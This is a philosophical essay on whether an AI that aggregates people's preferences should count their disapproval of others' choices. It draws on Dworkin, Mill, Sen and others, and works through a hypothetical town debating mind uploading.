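Dworkin replied that the message a ban sends to the minority depends on the reasons for it. If there were good evidence that the practice led to violent crime, officials could tell the minority that its interests must regrettably yield to everyone's safety. If the ban can be justified only by counting the majority's disgust, officials are telling the minority that it must suffer because others find its way of life disgusting. Dworkin finds that message nastier, and thinks a society committed to equality can't defend it.

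Dworkin says that a tyrant who banned all religion in a devout society would be insane or wicked, or would lack the basic concern that rulers owe their subjects. We can condemn him without mentioning rights. Rights are needed when a decision that injures some people really does seem to make the community as a whole better off. The natural complaint is then that the calculation of overall benefit gave too little weight to the people injured, which is a complaint about equality.

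The ten who want to upload could reasonably use both arguments. If the town banned uploading because the machines took electricity from the hospital, the ten would lose as much liberty as under a ban based on revulsion. Hart can explain why they would mind either ban, and Dworkin why the one based on revulsion would be worse.

The disagreement matters in practice because an exclusion rule doesn't protect anyone from other people's personal preferences. When 45 of the town's residents objected to living beside the machines, the ten lost even though the town had excluded condemnation. Anyone who agrees with Hart would also want to protect some liberties directly.

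Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, describes one way to do this, drawing on other parts of Dworkin's work. A right gives extra weight to certain preferences, such as the wish to speak freely. He thinks this is closer to why people value free speech, which they protect because speaking matters and not mainly because censors tend to have bad motives. But enough opposing preferences can outweigh any finite extra weight, and the billions of mild disapprovers in the earlier example might do so. Regan notes that a theory could avoid this by giving some preferences strict priority, so that no amount of ordinary satisfaction outweighs them.

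### What believers lose

People often care more about a moral cause than about anything they want for themselves. If someone has devoted her life to ending abortion or factory farming, an exclusion rule could count her preferences about food and housing but leave out the cause she cares about most.

In July 1976, Dworkin replied to readers' letters in The New York Review of Books, one of which claimed that arguments for welfare programmes, or for any kind of charity, must depend on external preferences (preferences about other people). He distinguished two ways to defend such a programme. An official can argue that fairness requires it, which Dworkin called an ideal argument and which anyone may challenge on its merits. Or an official can argue that most people think fairness requires it. Dworkin objects only to the second argument, and he objects to it even when the majority is right. A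 fair welfare programme is just as justified in a society that dislikes it, although it is less likely to pass.

Regan doubted that democracy could work this way. Dworkin had defended minimum wage laws as unlikely to depend on external preferences. Regan thought that almost every law in a large and varied democracy depends on them, and that minimum wage laws usually pass because people who don't earn the minimum wage think it just. By 1978 Dworkin himself had written that people will vote on their external preferences, and had asked how else they should decide whom to vote for. If people have a right against any law that probably reflects such preferences, they have rights against a great many laws. The 1994 article makes a similar objection, that the argument would create so many rights that the idea of a right would become trivial.

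In 1981 Dworkin answered that he had no objection to citizens voting for what they think just. Without such votes, no democracy could support foreign aid or conservation on behalf of later generations. But he condemned treating the fact that people hold such views as part of the case for what they want.

This answer protects believers in a democracy, because they can still campaign and vote. It helps them less when an AI does the aggregating, because a believer whose preference the AI leaves out may have no one to argue with. But Dworkin's complaint about popularity fits the AI better than it fits a parliament. A legislator who votes for a minimum wage can give reasons for it, and the vote is only a way to reach a decision. When an AI adds up people's preferences and acts on the result, the total is its reason for acting. So Regan's objection, though a good one against applying the rule to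 elections, mostly doesn't apply to an AI.

The 1981 essay also limits what believers can win by arguing. Under the right to moral independence, a government may not ban pornography for being degrading, even if it is. If one of Daniel's neighbours thought that uploading defiles people, he could say so, but the government couldn't ban uploading for that reason. Daniel's claim that uploading kills is different, because it concerns what the procedure does and doesn't depend on a low opinion of those who choose it. If he is right, he could win a ban, at least where the people who upload expect to survive.

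### Is leaving them out neutral?

Wanting to leave external preferences out of the count is itself an external preference, because it concerns how other people are treated. An opponent may therefore ask why Dworkin's external preference should win when Daniel's isn't counted.

Dworkin accepts the description, writing in his 1976 reply that nobody could be a liberal without holding some external preferences. But he asks officials to adopt his rule because of the argument he gives for it, not because many people want it. That argument would be as good or as bad if he were its only supporter.

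Hart illustrated his objection with the English reform of 1967, which repealed laws against homosexual relationships. He suggested that the disinterested preferences of liberals had decided the outcome, and asked how counting those preferences could deny anyone equal treatment. Dworkin replied that the reformers never used their own numbers as an argument, and that the case for reform would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had wanted it, although it would then have had no chance of passing. In the uploading town, the rule also applies to both sides. If some of the thirty wanted uploading permitted for the sake of the ten, the rule would exclude that preference along with Daniel's.

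The rule does not always favour permission, either. *Pornography* (2015) claims that Dworkin's argument helped to justify the prohibition he opposed, once feminists had described pornography as the subordination of women. If some men want pornography because they regard women as inferior, their wish depends on an external preference, and an official who applied the rule consistently would have to discount it.

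The rule treats a preference the same way whoever holds it, but its results aren't neutral. In the town, it turns a 120 to 80 win for a ban into an 80 to 0 win for permission. Dworkin never promised neutral results, and he says that a utilitarian can't be neutral between his own theory and the Nazi's. Believers can fairly say that they lost because a philosophical argument excluded their preferences before the count.

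Whoever adopts the rule therefore has to defend it on its merits, which means defending steps 1 and 4. Suppose an AI developer left out condemnation because a survey found that most people wanted it left out. The developer would be relying on the popularity of an external preference, which the rule forbids.

### From a state to an AI

Dworkin's argument implies that a government that justifies its laws by how well they satisfy people's preferences, and claims to treat citizens as equals, shouldn't justify a restriction by the number of people who despise those it restricts. It may still restrict them for other reasons. If pornography greatly increased violent crime, or kept enough people away from work to damage the economy, Dworkin would allow the government to restrain and perhaps ban it.

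Dworkin also allows some restrictions when motives are mixed. People who object to pornographic posters on the way to the shops may not want to look at them, or they may resent their neighbours for enjoying them. Often both are true, and Dworkin doubts that our words for motives are precise enough to separate the two. Ignoring all such objections would be unfair to people who care about their own surroundings, but counting them all would give weight to condemnation. His compromise is to permit a restriction only if it does no serious damage to the people restricted, even in their own eyes. He would let a town confine pornography shops to certain districts if customers had to travel no further than they would to buy a stereo. He would not let it forbid plain wrapping for customers who wanted privacy, because that rule would be meant to embarrass them. By the same test, a town could put the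 uploading machines on its outskirts but couldn't publish the names of the people who used them.

Dworkin's argument assumes a utilitarian starting point that he did not hold himself. He was asking which rights people should have if society already justifies its decisions by adding up preferences, and he doubted that any familiar form of utilitarianism was the best theory. Sartorius (1981), in *Dworkin on Rights and Utilitarianism*, thought he had still come too close to utilitarianism to take rights as seriously as they deserve. According to the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Dworkin, Ronald*, he was still defending the exclusion of preferences about other people in a 1996 book, and the legal scholar Paul Yowell has found his accounts of rights to be in tension with one another. An AI that combined values by bargaining or voting would need a new version of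 the argument, because Dworkin's is about adding up preferences.

An AI that adds up preferences could avoid the charge of contradiction in a way Dworkin himself describes. Someone could use the sum only to choose a constitution for people who disagree about justice. On this thin theory, as he calls it, the Nazi and the utilitarian are equally entitled to the constitution they prefer, so giving their preferences equal weight involves no contradiction. Dworkin sets this aside because the utilitarians he is answering offer a complete theory of justice, which AI developers often don't. A developer might say that it has no theory of justice and only wants a fair way to find out which rules people want its system to follow, and the Nazi argument doesn't refute that position.

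Whether the position is tolerable depends on what happens after the preferences are counted. When a country chooses a constitution, its legislatures and courts can still soften the result, and later generations can amend it. If an AI acts directly on the total, there may be no later point when anyone asks whether the result is just. The developer's modesty about justice would then make no difference to the ten people who couldn't upload. Dworkin's argument binds this developer only if we also assume that an AI with this kind of power must treat people as equals in what it does to them as well as in how it counts them. Most people accept something like that for governments, which is why Dworkin could start from it.

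Dworkin's right protects people against losing goods, opportunities and liberties, so it applies when an AI allocates these or sets rules that others must obey. It doesn't apply to everything an AI does. An assistant that works for Daniel can properly help him write to his member of parliament to demand a ban, and a chatbot that reports that 60% of people want uploading stopped takes nothing from the other 40%.

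An AI of that kind would also have to give believers something to replace a democracy's campaigns and elections. If it leaves Daniel's condemnation out of the count, it should still have some way to hear and check his reasons. Sixty people believing that uploading kills is not much evidence that it does. But if one of them could show that it does, the case for stopping uploading wouldn't depend on how many people wanted it stopped.

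## The harm principle and the distress of those who disapprove

Dworkin would let the town stop uploading if the process killed people who expected to survive. John Stuart Mill would have asked what those people knew about the risk. Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends the harm principle as a rule for both the law and the pressure of public opinion. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, the principle holds that only preventing harm to others justifies using power over a member of a "civilised community" against his will. His own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason.

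The rule covers adults of ordinary understanding, and it leaves Daniel some room. Mill thought a passer-by may pull back a man who is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. Whether a person survives uploading is uncertain at best, so Mill would probably have made the clinic explain the dispute to its customers and then left the choice to them.

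Mill thought people should care how others live, and should argue with them, advise them and warn them. He also let people act on a low opinion of someone. On Mill's view, Daniel may avoid an uploaded neighbour, as long as he doesn't make a show of it, and may caution others against following the example. Mill would not allow him to try to make the neighbour's life worse as a punishment.

An act also stops being a private matter when it breaks a definite obligation. Mill wrote that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. By the same reasoning, the town could act against a father who uploaded and left his children without support. His offence would be deserting them, just as if he had run away to sea.

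Mill tested the principle on a majority that is sincerely revolted. He imagined a mostly Muslim country that bans pork for everyone. The majority finds eating pork "really revolting" and believes that God abhors it. Their disgust goes beyond obedience to a religious rule, since Islam also forbids wine and, by Mill's account, Muslims think drinking it is wrong but not disgusting. The minority can't complain of religious persecution, because no religion requires anyone to eat pork. Mill concluded that the only sound objection to the ban is that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes.

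Mill's British readers would have readily agreed that a Muslim majority should not ban pork for everyone, so he added cases from Christian societies. Southern Europeans found a married clergy indecent, and the Puritans had suppressed theatres, music and dancing wherever they had the power. A reader who wants to ban what revolts him has to let other majorities do the same to him, unless he is willing to say that "we may persecute others because we are right".

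Some people who want bans say they are the injured party. Mill describes a bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, replies that they disregard his by persisting in their "abominable worship". Mill answers that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and another person's offence at his holding it. He compares the two feelings to an owner's wish to keep his purse and a thief's wish to take it.

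Mill's comparison works only if people own their lives as they own their purses. Someone who thinks our lives belong to God, or partly to the community, will say that Mill has assumed what he needed to prove. But the bigot also makes an assumption, that his hurt feelings give him a claim over how others worship.

### When disapproval hurts

The retort has more force when the hurt is severe. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff wrote that the mere presence of a Catholic may pain a devout Calvinist as much as "a blow to the face". C. L. Ten quotes him in a 1980 book on Mill, and the Victorian Web hosts a chapter of it as *The Traditional Interpretation*. If a punch is harm and the Calvinist's pain is as bad, it isn't obvious why the pain should be given no weight.

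Suppose 10,000 people live outside the town of 100. None of them will ever meet an uploaded person, but they all read that the town permits uploading, and each feels 0.1 units of distress. Their distress totals 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 units, while the ten uploaders together gain 80. The distress would still outweigh the gain if each outsider felt only slightly more than 0.008 units.

Dworkin's exclusion rule doesn't clearly deal with these outsiders. It excludes their wish that strangers not upload, because that is an external preference. But their wish not to lie awake feeling sick is about their own lives. If the AI counts this personal preference, it indirectly counts the condemnation that the rule excluded.

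### Whether the distress is harm

An AI built to satisfy preferences would find it hard to deny that the outsiders are harmed. The utilitarian R. M. Hare held that to harm someone is to frustrate a desire of his. In another chapter, *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, Ten points out that on this view a Jew who bothers nobody harms a fanatical Nazi by staying alive, and the more fanatical the Nazi is, the greater the harm. Hare accepted that the Nazi's desire ought to prevail if it were the stronger, but he thought it never could be. Ten allows that Hare may be right about extermination, but he is much less confident about majorities that want a minority deported or given fewer rights.

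Mill clearly didn't use the word "harm" so widely. He wrote that people should be free as long as what they do doesn't harm others, even if others think it foolish, perverse or wrong. Ten points out that this could mean either that disapproval is a small harm that freedom always outweighs, or that it is no harm at all. He thinks Mill meant the latter. On that reading, the outsiders' disapproval adds nothing to the case for a ban, whether there are 10,000 of them or ten billion.

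Mill then needs an account of harm that excludes their distress, and interpreters have struggled to find one. J. C. Rees suggested that harm means damage to a person's interests, which depend on what a society recognises as important. Richard Wollheim objected that this lets prevailing opinion decide how much freedom people have, although Mill wrote *On Liberty* to resist prevailing opinion. Under Rees's definition, if a society recognised an interest in living among unaltered humans, anyone who uploaded their mind would harm everybody else.

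Ten himself suggests that harm mostly means breaking the rules, or damaging the institutions, that any society needs to survive. He takes these rules from H. L. A. Hart. People can injure each other and need food that others could steal, so every society needs rules against violence and theft, and some rule that makes promises binding. Uploading doesn't break any of these rules merely by distressing people. But a society can survive under many different sets of property rules, as Ten admits, so survival alone can't settle which losses of property count as harm.

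Some scholars read Mill as saying that harm always involves the violation of a right, but *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* argues that violating a right is sufficient for harm, not necessary. Stephen McLeod and a co-author base the distinction between harming people and merely affecting them on the difference between needs and attitudes. This seems a promising way to treat the outsiders' distress, which comes from an attitude. But if the distress stops them sleeping for a month, it also interferes with a need.

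### Distress that depends on a moral belief

Morality-dependent distress is distress that a person feels only because they believe that what others do is wrong. Wollheim argued that a utilitarian, who judges acts by the pleasure and pain they cause, must ignore this distress to avoid circular reasoning.

If an act benefits some people by b in total, distresses N others by d each, and has no other effects, a utilitarian who counts the distress will judge it wrong whenever N × d is greater than b. But the N people are distressed only because they already believe the act is wrong. If enough of them believe it strongly enough, their belief makes the act wrong in the utilitarian's calculation. Wollheim thought this absurd and concluded that the utilitarian has to calculate as if nobody had yet formed moral attitudes.

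Ten finds several faults in this argument. Most people who feel this distress aren't utilitarians. They think the act is wrong because of God's law or human dignity, so their belief isn't circular. Their pain exists before the utilitarian starts counting, and it looks like a fact he has to take into account.

Ten also separates whether an act is wrong from whether to ban it. Even if the outsiders' distress can't make uploading wrong, a ban is a different act with its own effects, including relief for 10,000 people. This objection matters a good deal for an AI, which will usually have to decide what to permit or prevent and may never need to decide whether uploading is wrong.

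Wollheim would count immediate revulsion, since it doesn't depend on thinking that anyone has done wrong. Oddly, this means that the distress of an outsider who shudders at uploading and can't say why would count, but the distress of one who has thought about it for years and concluded that it offends human dignity would not. Mill would have ignored both reactions, but Ten concludes that he could do so only by giving up the utilitarian view that all pain counts.

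If Wollheim's rule is justified, one way to apply it is to ask whether a person's distress would remain if they stopped thinking the act wrong. An outsider who is distressed because he believes that uploading defiles people would probably feel nothing without that belief. A mother whose son has uploaded by a method that destroyed his brain might grieve just as much even if she saw nothing wrong in uploading, because she thinks he is dead. Daniel's distress about his neighbours may be partly like the mother's, so the rule wouldn't exclude all of it.

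The mother's grief and Daniel's would still rest on a factual belief that might be false. Ten notes that a utilitarian has to count the terror of someone who wrongly believes that a murderer is after him. But the police should find out whether the belief is true and tell the frightened man, rather than arrest the innocent suspect. An AI could treat Daniel's distress the same way, although evidence about survival may be much harder to get than evidence about a murder plot.

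Ten also imagines Sabbatarians whose distress at Sunday entertainments makes them physically ill. Feinberg suggested that such an illness is caused by the person's extreme sensitivity and not by what other people do. Ten replies that the entertainments still help cause the illness. He thinks it is better to ask whether a ban is the least burdensome remedy. It might be easier to keep the sensitive person from hearing about the entertainments, or to help him face them calmly. If neither worked, a utilitarian could still say that one person's illness is a lesser evil than banning the entertainments for everyone.

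That last reply depends on numbers, as utilitarian defences of liberty generally do. Ten compares two writers who both counted moral distress to show how much the numbers can vary. Rolf Sartorius thought counting it would hardly weaken the case for liberty. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian critic of Mill, also counted the pleasure people take in seeing offenders punished, and thought the law should punish the grosser kinds of vice.

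Sartorius also argued that an absolute rule against interference makes sense if interference is usually a mistake and nobody can reliably identify the exceptions. This is a good reason to limit parliaments and police forces, but it would be a weaker reason to limit an AI that could identify the exceptions. A developer who relied on this argument would therefore have to expect the protection against interference to weaken as the AI improved.

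### Punishing people because others object

In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), Hart discussed the distress people feel from the bare knowledge that others are doing what they think wrong. Anyone who thinks a practice seriously wrong will tend to feel some of this distress on learning of it, so Hart argued that punishing people for causing it amounts to punishing them because others object. People would be free to do only what nobody seriously objects to, a freedom he thought was hardly worth having.

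A utilitarian can reply that Hart exaggerates. If distress is only weighed against other interests, people remain free to do whatever matters more to them than it distresses others. This is a fair reply for a village, but it is much weaker for an AI that serves the whole world, because the distress of billions of people could outweigh the interests of the ten uploaders even if each person felt hardly any.

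Counting distress also gives people a reason to cultivate it. If the AI defers to groups that suffer enough, a group that wants its way can dwell on what offends it and teach its children to do the same. The distress would be real, so the group needn't be dishonest. Mill thought that the demand for other people to resemble us "grows by what it feeds on". If he was right, an AI that met the demand would strengthen it.

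Mill saw a similar claim in the temperance movement of his day. The secretary of an association that wanted to prohibit alcohol said the trade in strong drink invaded his "social rights", partly by weakening the society around him. Mill replied that this amounted to a right to have everyone else act exactly as they ought, with each claimant deciding what that meant. A right not to be distressed by other people's wrongdoing would work in much the same way.

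Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, goes further, arguing that Mill must have seen such distress as a positive good. Mill believed that societies improve when people with opposed ideas confront each other and lose their complacency. Because this is unpleasant, some distress is a sign that it is happening. Waldron thinks this view conflicts with Mill's utilitarianism only on a crude version that counts only pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

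This explains why Mill wouldn't want the law to remove moral distress, but it doesn't make distress something to maximise. If the AI counted the outsiders' 1,000 units as a gain, it ought to upset them more. It also matters whether the distress leads to any argument. An outsider who writes to the town may learn something and teach the town something, while one who lies awake and tells nobody only suffers. *Feeling Wronged* (2021) describes moral distress as a demand for other people's attention, and denies that it proves anyone has done wrong. If that is right, an AI should respond to distress by hearing the complaint, but this doesn't determine how much weight to give the feeling.

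### Offence that people can't avoid

So far the distress has come from knowing about uploading. Seeing or hearing it is different, and even Mill thought that the law could stop some acts in public that it should allow in private. Feinberg worked out a fuller account in *Offense to Others* (1985). His offence principle allows the law to restrict conduct that seriously offends people even if it doesn't harm them. His example is a crowded bus where other passengers do one disgusting thing after another and you can't get off without missing an appointment.

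Feinberg would weigh how serious the offence is against how reasonable the conduct is. Offence is more serious if it is intense, lasts a long time and would affect almost anybody, and less serious if people could easily avoid it or chose to risk it. To judge the conduct, he asks how much it matters to the person doing it, whether it has any value to society, whether the person means to offend and whether they could do it somewhere else. He doesn't ask whether people have good reasons for being offended.

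If the clinic used a screen in the town square to show films of bodies collapsing, the town could reasonably make the clinic move it. People would have to pass the screen on their way to work, and the clinic could show the films indoors. An uploaded person who talked to friends in the street through a loudspeaker would be a harder case. Some residents might find this horrible, but they may well get used to it, and talking to friends matters a great deal to her.

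Outsiders can look away from a screen, but they can't stop knowing that the act takes place. If unavoidable offence is more serious, offence at this bare knowledge might seem to be the most serious kind. Feinberg answers that a person upset by bare knowledge is upset because he thinks the act is wrong, rather than thinking it wrong because it upsets him. He therefore has no personal grievance, and restricting the act on his account would enforce his morality, which Feinberg's principle doesn't allow.

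### Disgust as a warning

Patrick Devlin, an English judge, thought the law could sometimes enforce morality. In 1957 an official committee had recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting men, partly because it held that private morality was not the law's business. Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture, later published in *The Enforcement of Morals*.

Devlin argued that shared ideas about how to live hold a society together, as its government does. If people lose those ideas the society can fall apart, much as it can through treason, so it may use the law to protect them, and this argument doesn't require weighing anyone's pain. He therefore refused to set a theoretical limit on what the law may forbid. He thought legislators can't prove in advance which practices threaten the common morality, but he took real and widespread disgust among ordinary people as a sign that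 one does. Mere dislike is not enough, he said, and the law should tolerate as much freedom as the society can bear.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law* points out that Devlin publicly supported decriminalising gay sex in 1965, although critics often remember him as a defender of the ban. It adds that his private letters contradict the idea that he had changed his mind. On his view, then, a society may do better to tolerate something that disgusts it.

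Hart thought Devlin's case rested on "unwarranted assumptions as to matters of fact". Devlin gave little evidence that societies collapse when they stop enforcing their sexual morality. If he defined a society as its shared morality, he would not need evidence, but any change in morality would then destroy the society by definition, and the claim would give no one a reason for alarm. Hart also rejected the remaining option, that a majority may enforce its morality whatever it contains, because it would justify enforcing any prejudice that was popular enough.

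Still, counting individual cases can miss harms that appear only when many people do the same thing. Devlin made this point by asking what a society would be like if half its people got drunk every night, even in private. Little changes if three people in the town upload, but if half the town does, the school may close, and those who remain may find it hard to staff a fire brigade or find someone to marry. People who can't explain their unease at the first few uploads may be sensing this.

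Ten answers that Mill can accept all of this, because Mill ruled out certain reasons for legal interference, including disgust and disapproval, rather than marking off an area of life that the law may never enter. The loss of a fire brigade is a harm to others, and the town can look for evidence that uploading would cause it. If the evidence is weak, people's disgust doesn't make it stronger.

Perhaps the town should at least use disgust to decide where to look for evidence. This modest use of Devlin's idea fits the sixty residents who want uploading stopped better than it fits the 10,000 outsiders. The outsiders don't belong to the town, so their disgust is a poor guide to what holds it together. On Devlin's argument, a thousand more of them would hardly matter, but if everyone's disgust were added up, each one would strengthen the case for a ban.

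Martha Nussbaum doubts that disgust is a reliable guide even to this extent. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) she argues that nuisance law rightly deals with disgust at something physically present that a person can't easily escape, such as the stench of a neighbour's sewage, because it is much like a physical injury. But she thinks the law should give no weight to disgust at the thought of what people are doing out of sight. She points out that majorities have repeatedly imagined Jews, women and gay men as dirty or contaminating and used that disgust to keep them down.

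Her contrast can be applied to the residents who objected to living beside the machines. Heat, noise and glare are nuisances, and the town can limit them for any building. It could then ask whether the residents would mind an identical building full of ordinary computers. If they wouldn't mind, their objection is to what the machines contain, and Nussbaum would set it aside. Some would reasonably reply that feelings like this should count when they concern people's homes. Many people wouldn't live next to a crematorium, however clean it was, and planners who take that into account don't usually think they are wronging the dead.

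### Copies, new minds and hidden facts

Mill assumed that it is clear who is affected by an act, but uploading may change that. Suppose a woman uploads by a method that leaves her body alive, so she and her copy both exist. Before uploading, she agreed that the copy would spend ten years sorting records. The copy remembers agreeing but now refuses. If the copy is still her, she has changed her mind about her own life. If it is somebody else, she has committed another person to forced labour, and the harm principle allows the town to intervene.

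Mill wouldn't have enforced the agreement in either case, since he thought nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery. But the harm principle doesn't determine how many people there are. An outsider who is distressed about the copy is also claiming that someone is being harmed, so an AI can't dismiss his distress as mere disapproval until it has a view on whether the copy is a person.

Minds made from scratch raise a different difficulty. People usually say that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A new mind would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say that its maker left it worse off, even if its life is miserable. Mill nonetheless called it a crime against a child to give it life without at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence. Most people would presumably say the same of a mind made to suffer, provided that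 it can suffer. The case is less clear for a mind designed to enjoy serving its maker, because it has no complaint and the only people upset are those who disapprove.

The last case concerns what an AI lets the outsiders know. Ten suggested that keeping a sensitive person from hearing about other people's conduct may be less burdensome than a ban. An AI that controlled much of what people read could do this for all 10,000. The totals below leave out the town's other residents.

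| Policy | Uploaders | Outsiders' distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permit uploading openly | +80 | −1,000 | −920 |
| Permit uploading and hide it | +80 | 0 | +80 |

If the AI counts only felt distress, hiding the facts is the best policy. If it counts whether people get what they want, hiding them achieves much less, because the outsiders' wish that nobody upload goes unmet whether or not they find out. Hare would say that they are harmed without knowing it. An AI that ignored that wish but still counted distress would have the strongest reason to hide the facts.

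Mill lists "falsehood or duplicity" among the acts that injure others, along with violating their rights. If he is right, deceiving the outsiders would harm them in a way that uploading does not. It would also prevent the arguments that Waldron thinks Mill valued. The AI needn't announce every upload, since people are entitled to some privacy. But if an outsider asked whether the town permitted uploading, sparing him 0.1 units of distress would be a poor reason to lie.

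## What goes wrong when every preference about others is counted

The case for ignoring condemnation has so far been moral, and an AI developer might not accept it. She might think it presumptuous to throw out anything people want, and build an AI that counts Daniel's wish to stop others from uploading just as it counts Ruth's wish not to upload herself. But counting every preference causes problems even if she is unmoved by Dworkin or Mill. The AI's instructions can contradict each other, and some ways of settling disagreements give the most power to the people who most want to hurt others.

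### One slot, two people

In "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal" (1970), Amartya Sen proved that no rule for group decisions can meet two modest requirements for every set of preferences that people might have. One is unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle. If everybody prefers one outcome to a second, the group must rank the first higher. The other is a minimum of personal liberty. At least two people must each have some private matter on which the group's ranking follows their own preference, even if everyone else disagrees. Sen's example was whether a person sleeps on their back or their side.

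Sen illustrated the conflict with a prude, a lewd reader and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Uploading can produce the same conflict. Suppose a clinic has a single slot, and only Ann and Ben could take it. Ann finds uploading revolting, so she would most like nobody to do it, but she would rather go herself than let Ben enjoy it. Ben would like to upload, but he would like it even more if Ann had to, so he ranks Ann first, then himself, then nobody.

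Ann's private matter is whether she uploads or nobody does. She prefers nobody, so the group must rank nobody above Ann. Ben's private matter is whether he uploads or nobody does, and he prefers to upload, so the group must rank Ben above nobody. Both of them would rather Ann uploaded than Ben, so by unanimity the group must rank Ann above Ben. If ">" means "ranks above", the result is

Ann > Ben > nobody > Ann

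The ranking is circular, so the AI breaks a requirement whatever it does. If it uploads Ann, it overrides her preference about her own body. If it uploads Ben, it chooses an outcome that they both like less than another available one. If it uploads nobody, it overrides Ben's preference about his own life.

If we now leave out what Ann and Ben want for each other, Ann wants not to upload and doesn't care whether Ben does. Ben wants to upload, and if he can't, he doesn't care whether Ann does. The table shows which outcome the group must rank higher in each comparison.

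| Comparison | Whose preference settles it | Every preference counts | Only preferences about one's own life count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann or nobody | Ann's | Nobody | Nobody |
| Ben or nobody | Ben's | Ben | Ben |
| Ann or Ben | Both, if they agree | Ann | Ben |

Only the last row changes. Ann and Ben still agree, but now they agree that Ben should have the slot. The ranking is Ben first, nobody second and Ann last, so Ben uploads and the circle disappears. Leaving out only one person's wishes about the other would also have removed the circle, because Ann and Ben would have disagreed about the last row, so unanimity would not have applied.

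The problem can arise even when nothing is scarce. In a 1974 example by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a woman and a man who are neighbours and hate each other are painting their houses. She loves blue and hates red, and he loves green and hates yellow. Each would accept the colour they hate if the other had to do the same. If both choose freely, she paints hers blue and he paints his green, although both would have preferred hers red and his yellow. Julian Blau proved in 1975 that Sen's paradox arises only when people have "nosy" preferences, which depend on what others do as well as on what they do themselves.

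An AI that adds up strengths of preference never ranks outcomes in a cycle, because totals can always be ordered. But it can still give the slot to the wrong person. Suppose that, compared with nobody uploading, Ann would lose 3 units by uploading and 5 if Ben uploaded, while Ben would gain 4 by uploading and 6 if Ann did. Uploading Ann scores 6 − 3 = 3, uploading Ben scores 4 − 5 = −1, and uploading nobody scores 0. The AI uploads Ann, even though Ben wants to upload and she doesn't. If it counts only what each wants for their own life, uploading Ben scores 4 and uploading Ann scores −3.

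### Ways out that leave the preferences in

Sen suggested that people with liberal values may have to give up unanimity in some cases. The AI could ignore an agreement that rests on what people want for each other. Ann would then have a say only over her own case and Ben only over his, so Ben would get the slot.

Setting aside an agreement between Ann and Ben means refusing them something they both want, when nobody else is affected. The AI could say it is protecting Ann from a procedure she finds revolting, but Ann might reasonably reply that she had already taken her revulsion into account. The AI would also need to know why people agree. Two sisters might both prefer that the sicker one has the last dose of a medicine, and the healthier one's preference is then about somebody else. An AI that set aside every agreement of this kind would ignore generous preferences as well as spiteful ones.

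Sen's critics, including Gibbard, have mostly objected that he misdescribes rights, because people can trade their rights away. Ann could sign a contract to take the slot if Ben gives up his claim to it. Both prefer that result to Ben's uploading, and neither is forced into it. Gibbard proposed a weaker liberty requirement that allows such contracts, and argued that it is consistent with unanimity whatever people's preferences are.

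But somebody would have to enforce the contract. Once Ben has promised to stay away, Ann gets her favourite outcome by not turning up for her upload. To hold her to her promise, the clinic would have to upload her against her will, and few people would want a court to order an irreversible operation just because the patient had once agreed to it.

Contracts are more attractive when they only require people to refrain from something. In the town of 100, the sixty who wanted uploading stopped valued this at a total of 120 units, and the ten who wanted to upload would lose a total of 80 by giving it up. If people could pay each other in these units, the sixty could offer the ten between 80 and 120 not to upload. Objectors would then have to pay for what they want, which nobody in the surveys had to do. But each of the sixty would be tempted to let the others pay, and residents who had never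 thought of uploading could claim to want it and collect the fee.

Marc Masat has suggested that people could take turns. If Ann chooses first, she knows that Ben will take the slot if she declines it, so she takes it herself, and no contract is needed. But if Ben chooses first, he knows that Ann would leave the slot empty if he declined it, so he takes it. The AI would therefore determine the outcome by deciding who goes first. Taking turns also fails if the clinic has plenty of slots, because Ann can't keep Ben out by uploading.

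Sen's other suggestion was to rely less on rules and more on people developing values that respect each other's personal choices. That would work, since the paradox disappears if enough people are like Ruth. But an AI has to work with the values people already have. If it tried to make people more tolerant so that their preferences would combine neatly, it would be changing the values it was supposed to aggregate.

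### An AI that negotiates for everyone

Much of the discussion of AI and condemnation concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI so capable that it could settle the future of the world. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought such a system should ideally do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act only where most people, improved in this way, would want the same thing. If nearly everyone would want to stay alive but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI would keep them alive and let them choose their own toppings. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend this as the goal of anybody's first advanced AI, because it would be very hard to get right.

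Some condemnation might disappear with the improvement. In one of Arbital's examples, a campaigner wants green shoes outlawed and believes he is acting out of kindness. If he could see all the emotions motivating him, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change his mind.

Where people would still disagree, the AI needs a procedure for deciding. Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority vote, which would let many people with weak preferences defeat a few with strong ones. He turned to an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates, who bargain and vote. In Yudkowsky's version, the delegates would represent people instead of theories.

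Thomas Cederborg, a researcher who looks for flaws in proposed goals for very powerful AI, describes this version in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). Every human being has a software delegate, which Cederborg assumes is perfectly faithful. The delegates vote only once, on which new AI the system should build to replace itself, because a series of separate votes could leave the system preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, as in Sen's circle. While they bargain, the delegates must all act as though the result will depend on chance, although it won't.

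The pretended lottery can be thought of most simply as a draw in which one delegate, picked at random, dictates everything. This draw is the baseline, which is what delegates expect if they reach no agreement. A delegate will accept a deal only if it is at least as good as the draw for the person she represents.

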